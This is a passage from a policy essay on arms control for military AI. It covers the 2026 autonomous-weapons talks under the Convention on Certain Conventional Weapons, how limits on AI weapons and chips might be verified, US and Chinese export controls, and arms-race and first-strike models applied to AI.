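- During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without the presumption.
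- At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer stated that any part of the instrument would be binding.
- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions that were dropped in the last step. Delegates said informally that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Nobody outside the delegation can tell whether that was true or a bargaining position, but either way, rewording the draft could not win Russia's agreement.

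The majority had made most of its concessions by then. Stanciuc reports that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico the treaty's supporters feared leaving with nothing. Without an agreed mandate, the expert group would have had no task for 2027, which would have hurt the supporters far more than Russia or the United States. Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning.

### What the parties adopted

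The parties formally endorsed the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. They then gave the group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop by consensus an instrument "without prejudging its nature", the same wording as in 2023. The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to these weapons, and how states should put them into practice. 日本時事新聞 takes these terms from the final document that the UN's disarmament office published as adopted.

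The group must examine how existing law applies, what measures would help states comply with it, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, brief the parties that November, and deliver its report to their 2028 meeting.

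The decision therefore leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, whether it will prohibit anything, and whether states need new law. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so it can recommend a protocol only if Russia and the United States agree. Even then, the parties would have to agree again in 2028 before a protocol existed.

Officials and campaigners judged the result differently. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules.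 Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The new mandate goes somewhat further than earlier ones. The 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate", but applied it to "possible measures". The 2023 mandate was for the elements of an instrument, and the new one is for the instrument itself. Løvold's judgement that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is a little too strong. The United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding document, and got neither. But both countries can still refuse a binding text later, which matters more than the timetable to a government that wants to avoid one.

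### The case for consensus

Japan has made the most careful argument for staying with consensus. In views it submitted to the UN in 2024, it held that rules on autonomous weapons can be effective only if all the states with advanced technology take part, and that agreement among them is the way to achieve this. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol that China, Russia, North Korea and the United States did not join would restrict Japan's forces but not its neighbours' weapons. A treaty that covers only states without these weapons might protect very few people.

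The treaty's supporters can fairly reply that consensus does not bring those powers under the rules either. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia or the United States could let one pass and then decline to ratify it. Consensus gives them a large say over the content, as the cuts to the September text show, without committing them to anything.

Governments have blocked a protocol they would not have to join, which suggests they expect it to affect them anyway. A treaty with a hundred members could make autonomous weapons harder to export, complicate operations with allies who had joined, and give critics a standard for judging every strike. These effects are plausible but not certain, and a government that feels directly threatened may keep the weapon despite the criticism.

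Delay also hurts the states that want a ban more than those that prefer guidelines. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador. While delegates look for agreement, armies buy the weapons, train with them and come to depend on them, which makes a later ban harder to accept. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. But a rule that governments adopt early may rest on poor guesses about what the technology will do, which is one reason the United States gives for preferring guidelines.

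### Negotiating outside the CCW

Supporters who have given up on consensus can point to two treaties negotiated outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW parties restricted landmines further but did not ban them. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The CCW parties later failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Norway then started a similar process, ten years after the Mine Ban Treaty was signed, and it produced a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

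Both processes worked because governments that opposed the aim had no power to stop them. Participants committed to the goal at the start and could vote at the final conferences if consensus failed. Shortly before the review conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process" for autonomous weapons. She said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal restriction in the CCW.

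The drawback of this route is that the powers with the most weapons may not join. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined either treaty. A treaty without India would lose much of its purpose for Pakistan.

The General Assembly offers a second route because it can convene a negotiation by majority vote and invite every state. It can also adopt a text that failed to win consensus elsewhere, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference, and within days the treaty's supporters took the draft to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Opponents could take part in such talks and try to weaken the text, but they could not block it on their own.

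Article 8 of the CCW also lets a majority of the parties require the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol, a power they have not used. That would take 65 states, and 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate by August 2026. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. Unless delegates agreed to read the article differently, Russia could block the protocol even if it failed to prevent the negotiations.

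No government is leading any of these routes yet. Many treaty supporters, including Pakistan and much of the Non-Aligned Movement, have asked for a protocol under the CCW, and the October resolution also directed its appeal there. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. But the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait, because until the expert group reports in 2028 they can respond to any invitation by saying that the Geneva talks are still under way.

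## Verifying limits and restricting supply

A government that gives up a weapon by treaty needs a way to verify that its rivals have too. For most military AI, no reliable way exists yet. Governments can try to develop one with their rivals' cooperation, or they can act without that cooperation and try to keep the technology out of their rivals' hands.

### How much inspectors may see

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, although doing so would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states refuse such access because inspectors learn more than they came to check. A team that visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the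 base.

An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by using what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k for a probability λ of obtaining the weapon, and monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. The state has no reason to cheat in secret if

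δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the value of cheating, which is the gain G from having the weapon multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the benefit of the agreement compared with its collapse, and the bracket is the probability that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because monitoring detects the attempt first. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

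As an invented example, let λ be 0.1, k be 1 and S be 20, and ignore the discount. If the weapon is worth 50 to the cheater, monitoring must catch at least 11% of attempts. If it is worth 100, monitoring must catch at least 39%. If the inspected state cannot safely allow inspections that would catch more than 30%, the two states can limit the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 100. In general, an agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

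The model implies that the two states could always reach an agreement if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, no matter how tempting the weapon was. So mistrust alone does not prevent arms control.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard. During the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The worries about spying found in the archives may not have decided every outcome,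 but the same pattern recurs in very different settings.

Better sensors do not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) extends the argument to small satellites and AI, pointing out that a tool that makes monitoring more effective may also make espionage more effective, and so make openness riskier.

### Where AI fits

The trade-off between detecting breaches and protecting secrets is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. When it is low, a state needs more intrusive monitoring to detect a breach. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

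| Easy to tell apart? | Widely integrated? | Prospects for agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Best | Long-range missiles since about 1970 |
| No | No | Modest, usually with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
| Yes | Yes | Modest, with limited inspections or none | Warships |
| No | Yes | Worst | Drones, cyber weapons |

Long-range missiles show how much it can matter whether a weapon can be told apart from similar technology. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on these missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites at the time, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in underground silos. American analysts could use satellite images to tell the two apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

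Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies. They call the worst combination a "dead zone" and found only one agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Whatever distinguishes a military system from a civilian one will probably lie deep in its code, and governments will not show that code to a rival because so many of their other systems depend on similar software.

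This is a forecast, and the data behind it cover weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not technologies that only improve other weapons. It also treats AI as one technology, although some parts, such as large data centres, are visible from space and others, such as a drone's targeting software, are invisible even to someone holding the drone.

### Two drones and one update

Suppose an army owns two drones from the same production line, with the same camera, processor and warhead. One attacks only after a pilot confirms the target. The other has received a software update that lets it select and attack a vehicle by itself. A treaty permits the piloted drone and forbids the autonomous one.

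An inspector cannot tell the drones apart by weighing, measuring or X-raying them, so she has to examine their software. This may also show her which vehicles a drone recognises, from what distance, and what camouflage confuses it. Her own army could use that information to hide its tanks, so the drone's owner has a good reason to refuse the inspection.

Even if the owner agrees to an inspection, the findings may be out of date within a day, because an army could convert all its drones in that time. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could update its software after the inspectors leave, which is far quicker than building another missile.

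The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

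Lamberth and Scharre suggest two technical ways to handle software updates. A device on each drone could alert inspectors whenever the drone's software changes. But armies often update software just before they expect to fight, so a routine improvement could look like a breach when fighting already seems likely. Alternatively, the manufacturer could store the permitted code in memory that nobody can rewrite. The army could not then correct faults or respond to new jamming, and few commanders would accept that.

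### Checking decisions, tests and airframes

Inspectors could check how people use a weapon instead of what its software can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that checks a weapon's mission against coded rules, records each result, and links it to the officer who approved the plan. Some of the checks would wait until the weapon regained its radio link.

For a rival to trust such records, a state would have to prove that it had not rewritten them later. It could do this with hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. If anyone alters a file, its hash changes. The officer would sign the approval with a digital key, the system would add the time, area and permitted targets, and the state would hand over only the hash of the entry. After a suspicious strike, the state could release the entry, and investigators could check that it matched the hash.

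The method would protect most operational secrets, but it would prove little. A signature identifies the officer who approved a strike but does not show how long the officer thought about it. An army could also leave illegal strikes out of the log. The design remains a proposal, and no state has offered a rival access to such records.

Foreign observers could also watch tests on a firing range, where they could jam both drones' radio links and see which one turned back. Lamberth and Scharre favour rules about behaviour that outsiders can see, such as how an uncrewed ship acts near other vessels, because it does not matter which algorithm produces the behaviour. But a test shows only what one version of the software did under the conditions the observers chose. To confirm that the army uses the same version in the field, the observers would need access to the drones deployed there.

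A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

The simplest way to verify limits on military AI is to count hardware, which inspectors can do without reading any code. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile because they could not easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

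A ban on all military drones would greatly reduce armies' capabilities, since they would lose piloted drones along with autonomous ones. It would also be only partly verifiable, because many military drones look like civilian models. Counting works better for large systems, such as uncrewed warships or combat aircraft, which no one could assemble from parts in a warehouse.

### Checking chips and data centres

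Most research on AI verification in 2025 and 2026 has concerned the computers that train and run large models. The resulting proposals are usually meant to limit the most capable civilian systems, but would also apply to large models that armed forces use for planning or intelligence. They would do much less to limit drones, whose software is small enough to run on board and needs far less computing power to train.

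*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three parts: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is the easiest part because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle follow each chip from the factory to its final location.

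Hidden data centres are the hardest part of verifying limits, and the difficulty depends on their size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure that size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Equivalent number of H100 chips | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size; satellites usually detect it |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
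| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and missed all four that drew less. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. The two researchers would not rule out a state hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Public records leave perhaps a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips unaccounted for.

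*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further and bring nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declared 97 production plants and verifiably destroyed most of them. However, chemical weapons plants had little other use, while companies would have to let monitors into data centres that earn them money.

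Once inspectors know about a data centre, they need to check its work without reading its secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for this:

1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of the data that passes in or out.
2. It rewrites the address information and timing of each message, where the operator might otherwise hide a signal.
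3. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive, so that both sides know that only hashes have left the building.
4. The operator keeps the original data. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a separate secure facility.
5. That facility repeats the computation and checks the result, without showing the data to the inspectors.

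If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting. The design addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem because it raises the chance of detection while revealing very little else.

The method still has gaps. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out by cable, but it would not stop the computation itself, and guards would also have to stop anyone carrying the results out on a disk. Engineers cannot yet repeat every AI computation exactly. The method also covers only data centres that inspectors know about. Nobody has built the device, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could make a demonstration model in a few months.

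Another proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip and can certify what the chip did. If someone opens the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can also destroy the chip. But both governments would have to trust the second processor, and Cankaya and colleagues cite research that found no single way to rule out a fault that a capable state had hidden in its design or manufacture.

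*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic inspections of data centres as feasible with existing technology, but reports that the most demanding audits, which involve short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deception, are not.

Companies have also begun to track where chips are for a different purpose, export compliance. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the US Commerce Department uses the records in audits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use it.

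The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require location checks on chips. Companies might comply through inspections, written declarations or signals from the chip. Because signals take time to travel, a chip that responds to a server within ten milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by optical cable. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

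These tools serve American export law. China has no access to the records and little reason to trust them, so they do not amount to verification between the two countries.

### Restricting supply without consent

Export controls avoid the inspection problem because the supplier restricts its own companies and does not need the rival's agreement. They work only if the rival cannot buy the product elsewhere. The United States can also restrict sales of AI chips from other countries, because nearly all advanced chip factories use American equipment.

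In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chipmaking machines and advanced chips, including chips that foreign factories make with American tools. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

The Biden administration's last major rule, in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers and for the first time controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

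Policy then loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and safeguards against remote use by others. In May the department reminded exporters that the 2023 requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) says the reminder followed reports that some had bought better chips through countries such as Malaysia. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop their existing activities.

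The department also applied export law to finished AI models. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, as *Sovereign by necessity?* describes.

One large gap remained because a Chinese company could rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet without importing anything. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Officials who enforce this rule must find out who is renting the chips, not just inspect shipments. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to write it into law.

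On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

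The United States now tries to control remote use of its chips, while China's draft does not restrict remote use of Chinese models. China can therefore keep selling AI services abroad while limiting the transfer of the technology behind them.

### What the controls have achieved

The American controls have made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The new rule may also cause delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. This is a forecast about a rule only weeks old, and a company that wants the rule relaxed may have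 reason to stress the harm.

Chinese developers have also adapted by using chips designed to stay within the rules and building models that need less computing power. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably "many years behind", Reuters reported. The low orders could reflect a move to domestic suppliers, but they could also mean that Chinese companies were still renting better chips abroad. Bessent's estimate of the gap comes from a government that wants to show its policy works.

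The controls also encourage substitution because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, equipment makers can profit by redesigning their machines without American parts and selling them to China. If enough of them succeed, Washington will lose the power that made the controls possible.

The technology itself also limits how well supply controls work. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months, so after three years a developer needed only a sixteenth as much. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that controls may slow the training of future systems but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

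Nearly all of this evidence concerns commercial laboratories. A delay in releasing commercial models does not show that the Chinese armed forces have worse targeting software. A drone that recognises tanks also does not need the chips that the United States restricts. The controls are more likely to affect military uses that depend on the largest models.

### Are export controls arms control?

Some specialists count export controls as a form of arms control. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists them among the traditional tools, alongside treaties and confidence-building measures. It describes algorithms as hard to control but suggests that governments could regulate chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud infrastructure. Vaynman and Volpe include multilateral export controls among the agreements they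 study. Export controls can have an effect similar to a treaty's, since a country that cannot obtain a technology may end up with fewer weapons based on it.

The argument against counting supply controls as arms control is that the target has not agreed to them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, sanctions that constrain a rival's military are, like war and counter-arming, costly steps that a state takes when it has no agreement. The purpose may also differ, since Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, whereas arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense serves an interest that both rivals share. Whether the controls also make China less willing to cooperate on stability is a separate question.

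If arms control means restraint that states accept on their own weapons or conduct, the American chip rules don't qualify. They restrict the transfer of a technology, as some treaties do, but they leave the United States free to arm and China free to build whatever it can. Agreements among suppliers fit the definition better. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement, limit their own exports of certain missiles. The United States and China could similarly agree not to sell certain AI systems to third countries, each accepting the limit in return for the other doing the same.

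## How military AI can drive arms races and crises

Treaties and export controls have not kept AI out of the major powers' armed forces. Diplomats who take the arms-race-focused approach accept this and ask how the technology could push rivals into buying more weapons than they want, or into a war that neither side intends.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up competing even if neither wants to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each defends itself, and the steps that make one safer tend to make others less safe. A country that buys a thousand attack drones to defend its coast can also use them to raid its neighbour's. The neighbour cannot be sure which the buyer intends, so it buys drones too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

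Jervis thought the security dilemma would be milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive military AI are hard to tell apart. The software that guides an interceptor towards an incoming drone can also guide a drone towards a radar station, and a rival cannot see the difference from outside. The evidence on whether military AI favours defence is mixed. Small drones have made it very dangerous for troops to advance across open ground in Ukraine, which helps defenders, but large numbers of cheap drones can also exhaust an air defence system.

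A technology that gives attackers a moderate edge could do more harm than one that gives them a large edge, if the model in Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) is right. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence was much stronger than attack. As the attacker's advantage grew, the states' welfare fell at first and then rose again.

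### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned the idea of mutual arming into a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of countries A and B, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those arms grow. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, which is how much the cost of existing arms slows the growth of new ones. The constants g and h stand for grievances, the reasons a country has to arm regardless of what its rival does.

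If A adds one unit of arms and keeps it, B will eventually add l/b units in response, and A will answer each of those with k/a units of its own. A's original unit therefore leads it to add kl/(ab) more units in the next round. If this ratio is below 1, meaning ab > kl, each round is smaller than the last and the race levels off. If it is above 1, each round is larger and arms grow without limit.

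In the following invented example, both countries start with 50 units, fatigue is 0.2 a year and grievances add 10 units a year. Only the strength of the reaction differs.

| | Weak reaction (k = l = 0.1) | Strong reaction (k = l = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| kl/ab | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Arms of each country at the start | 50 | 50 |
| After 10 years | 82 | 308 |
| After 20 years | 93 | 1,008 |
| Eventually | 100 | No limit |

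One country that reacts weakly can prevent a runaway race. If A reacts strongly (0.3) and B weakly (0.1), kl/ab is 0.75 and the race levels off, though only at 500 units for A and 300 for B. Adding a third country can make a stable race run away. Two countries that each have a reaction of 0.15 would be stable, but if three such countries each react to both of the others, each country's total reaction of 0.3 exceeds its fatigue of 0.2 and arms grow without limit. This is a reason to doubt that the United States and China could settle an arms race without taking Russia into account.

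The model has a poor record with real arms races. Richardson tested it on the two alliances that fought the First World War, whose military spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and took this growth as support for the model. But as Smith points out, other causes can produce the same growth. Two countries with powerful arms industries may both spend more every year without reacting to each other, and so may two countries arming against a third. Richardson himself noted that historians mentioned arms races in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

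Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as racing. In most of the pairs, one side's spending was statistically independent of the other's. In the rest, the two interacted, but not in the way Richardson's equations describe. Smith concludes that there is little evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan came closest to fitting such equations between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

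Richardson thought runaway growth could be avoided, and called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are more useful for stating arguments clearly than for forecasting, and clearer arguments are needed in the debate over military AI.

### Is there an AI arms race?

In Richardson's arms race model, the constant g represents a country's reasons for buying AI that don't depend on its rival, such as the technology becoming useful. The term ky represents buying because the rival has bought, and the country is racing only to the extent that it buys for this reason. Both motives increase spending, so a rising budget alone does not show which one caused the increase.

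The United States and China appear to be reacting to each other's AI programmes. The United States announced its "Third Offset Strategy", which relied partly on AI and autonomy, in November 2014. China published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Pentagon issued its own AI strategy in February 2019. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented as a response to the size of China's forces.

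Dates and speeches are weak evidence, however, because officials who want money for a programme have an incentive to mention a rival. Spending figures are also inconclusive. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but China publishes no comparable figure, and both countries include much of their AI spending in budgets for aircraft, intelligence and logistics.

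The war in Ukraine offers better evidence, because each side buys in response to what the other has done. Both armies jam the radio links of the other's drones, and both have responded with drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, either by trailing a fibre-optic cable or by using software to recognise and follow the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The competition resembles what Smith calls an asymmetric arms race, in which the two sides build different things, as castle builders and makers of siege engines once did. But Russia and Ukraine are already at war, and armies at war have always adapted to each other quickly.

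The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that an AI system used by Israel in Gaza, called Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that some officers spent about twenty seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is accurate, it shows how heavily an army can come to rely on AI to help choose targets. It does not show an arms race, because Hamas had no comparable system for Israel to match.

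Some specialists reject the phrase "AI arms race." In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI did not show the rapid, reciprocal growth that scholars usually mean by an arms race. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like computing than a missile, and the military adoption of computers was not generally called an arms race. He did see a danger that fear of falling behind would lead militaries to field AI systems before testing them properly.

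Scharre's objection is convincing against the claim that AI has set off a runaway race in total military spending. It is less convincing for drones, because the war in Ukraine shows rivals buying them in response to each other, and every army that studies the war soon learns from it. The objection also has little bearing on the risk of war, because a technology that gives states a reason to strike first does so whether they bought it to match a rival or simply to modernise.

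### When a state would strike first

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could go to war because each feared that the other was afraid enough to attack first.

Let F be the cost of the war to a state that strikes first, and S the larger cost to a state whose rival strikes first. Peace costs nothing. If a government thinks its rival will attack with probability p, waiting has an expected cost of pS, while striking costs F for certain. On this reckoning the government should strike when

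p > F/S

When both sides have nuclear forces that would survive an attack, F is nearly as large as S, since the victim would still retaliate. In the invented figures below, F is 90 and S is 100, so a government would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack before striking. Suppose one state then develops sensors that can find most of its enemy's hidden missiles. It could destroy most of those missiles before they were launched in retaliation, which cuts its F to 30. For its enemy, S rises to 120.

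| Who has the sensors | F | S | Strikes if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Only this state | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Only its rival | 90 | 120 | 75% |
| Both states | 30 | 120 | 25% |

In the third row, a state that has gained no new capability still has a lower threshold than before, because it now has more to lose by waiting.

Schelling was interested in how each side's fear of the other's fear can push both toward attack. Suppose both states have the sensors, and each sees a 20% chance that the other will attack out of hostility. That is below the 25% threshold, so both should wait. But each also knows that the other is close to its own threshold and may strike out of fear. If this possibility adds ten percentage points, the estimate becomes 30%, and striking looks safer to both governments although neither has become more hostile. With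 thresholds of 90%, neither would have had much reason to suspect the other of panic, and an extra ten points would not have changed either state's decision.

The formula leaves out moral restraint, doubts about whether the strike would work, and the option of moving forces out of danger instead of using them. It also treats F as a known number, even though a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. These omissions mostly make a first strike look more attractive than it would to a real government. The formula is better for identifying which technologies increase the incentive to strike first than for predicting an attack.

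### How AI could lower the threshold, or raise it

The most direct effect would come from better tracking of missiles and submarines. *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, a 2018 Defense One report on a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes the fear that faster analysis of more sensor data could convince a country that its nuclear forces are vulnerable. The RAND researchers listed perceived capabilities alongside real ones. A government that wrongly believes its submarines can be tracked may still build more missiles or keep them ready to launch at short notice. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise concludes that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike forces. As long as enough of these forces can survive an attack, many other dangers matter less.

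Speed does not change F or S, but it gives a government less time to check its estimate of p. Some systems already have to act faster than people can. A December 2020 article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites programs that repel cyberattacks and devices on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rockets. Strategists worry less about such defensive systems than about offensive ones, though defensive systems can still misidentify a civilian aircraft.

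The risk grows when two fast systems meet. One navy might program its uncrewed boats to approach any unknown vessel and to treat jamming as the start of an attack, while another programs its boats to jam anything that comes within a kilometre. In a chance encounter, the first navy's boats would open fire within seconds, even though both navies' boats had worked as intended. The navies could not have found the problem in testing, because each keeps its software secret from the other. Analysts call the extreme version of this a "flash war".

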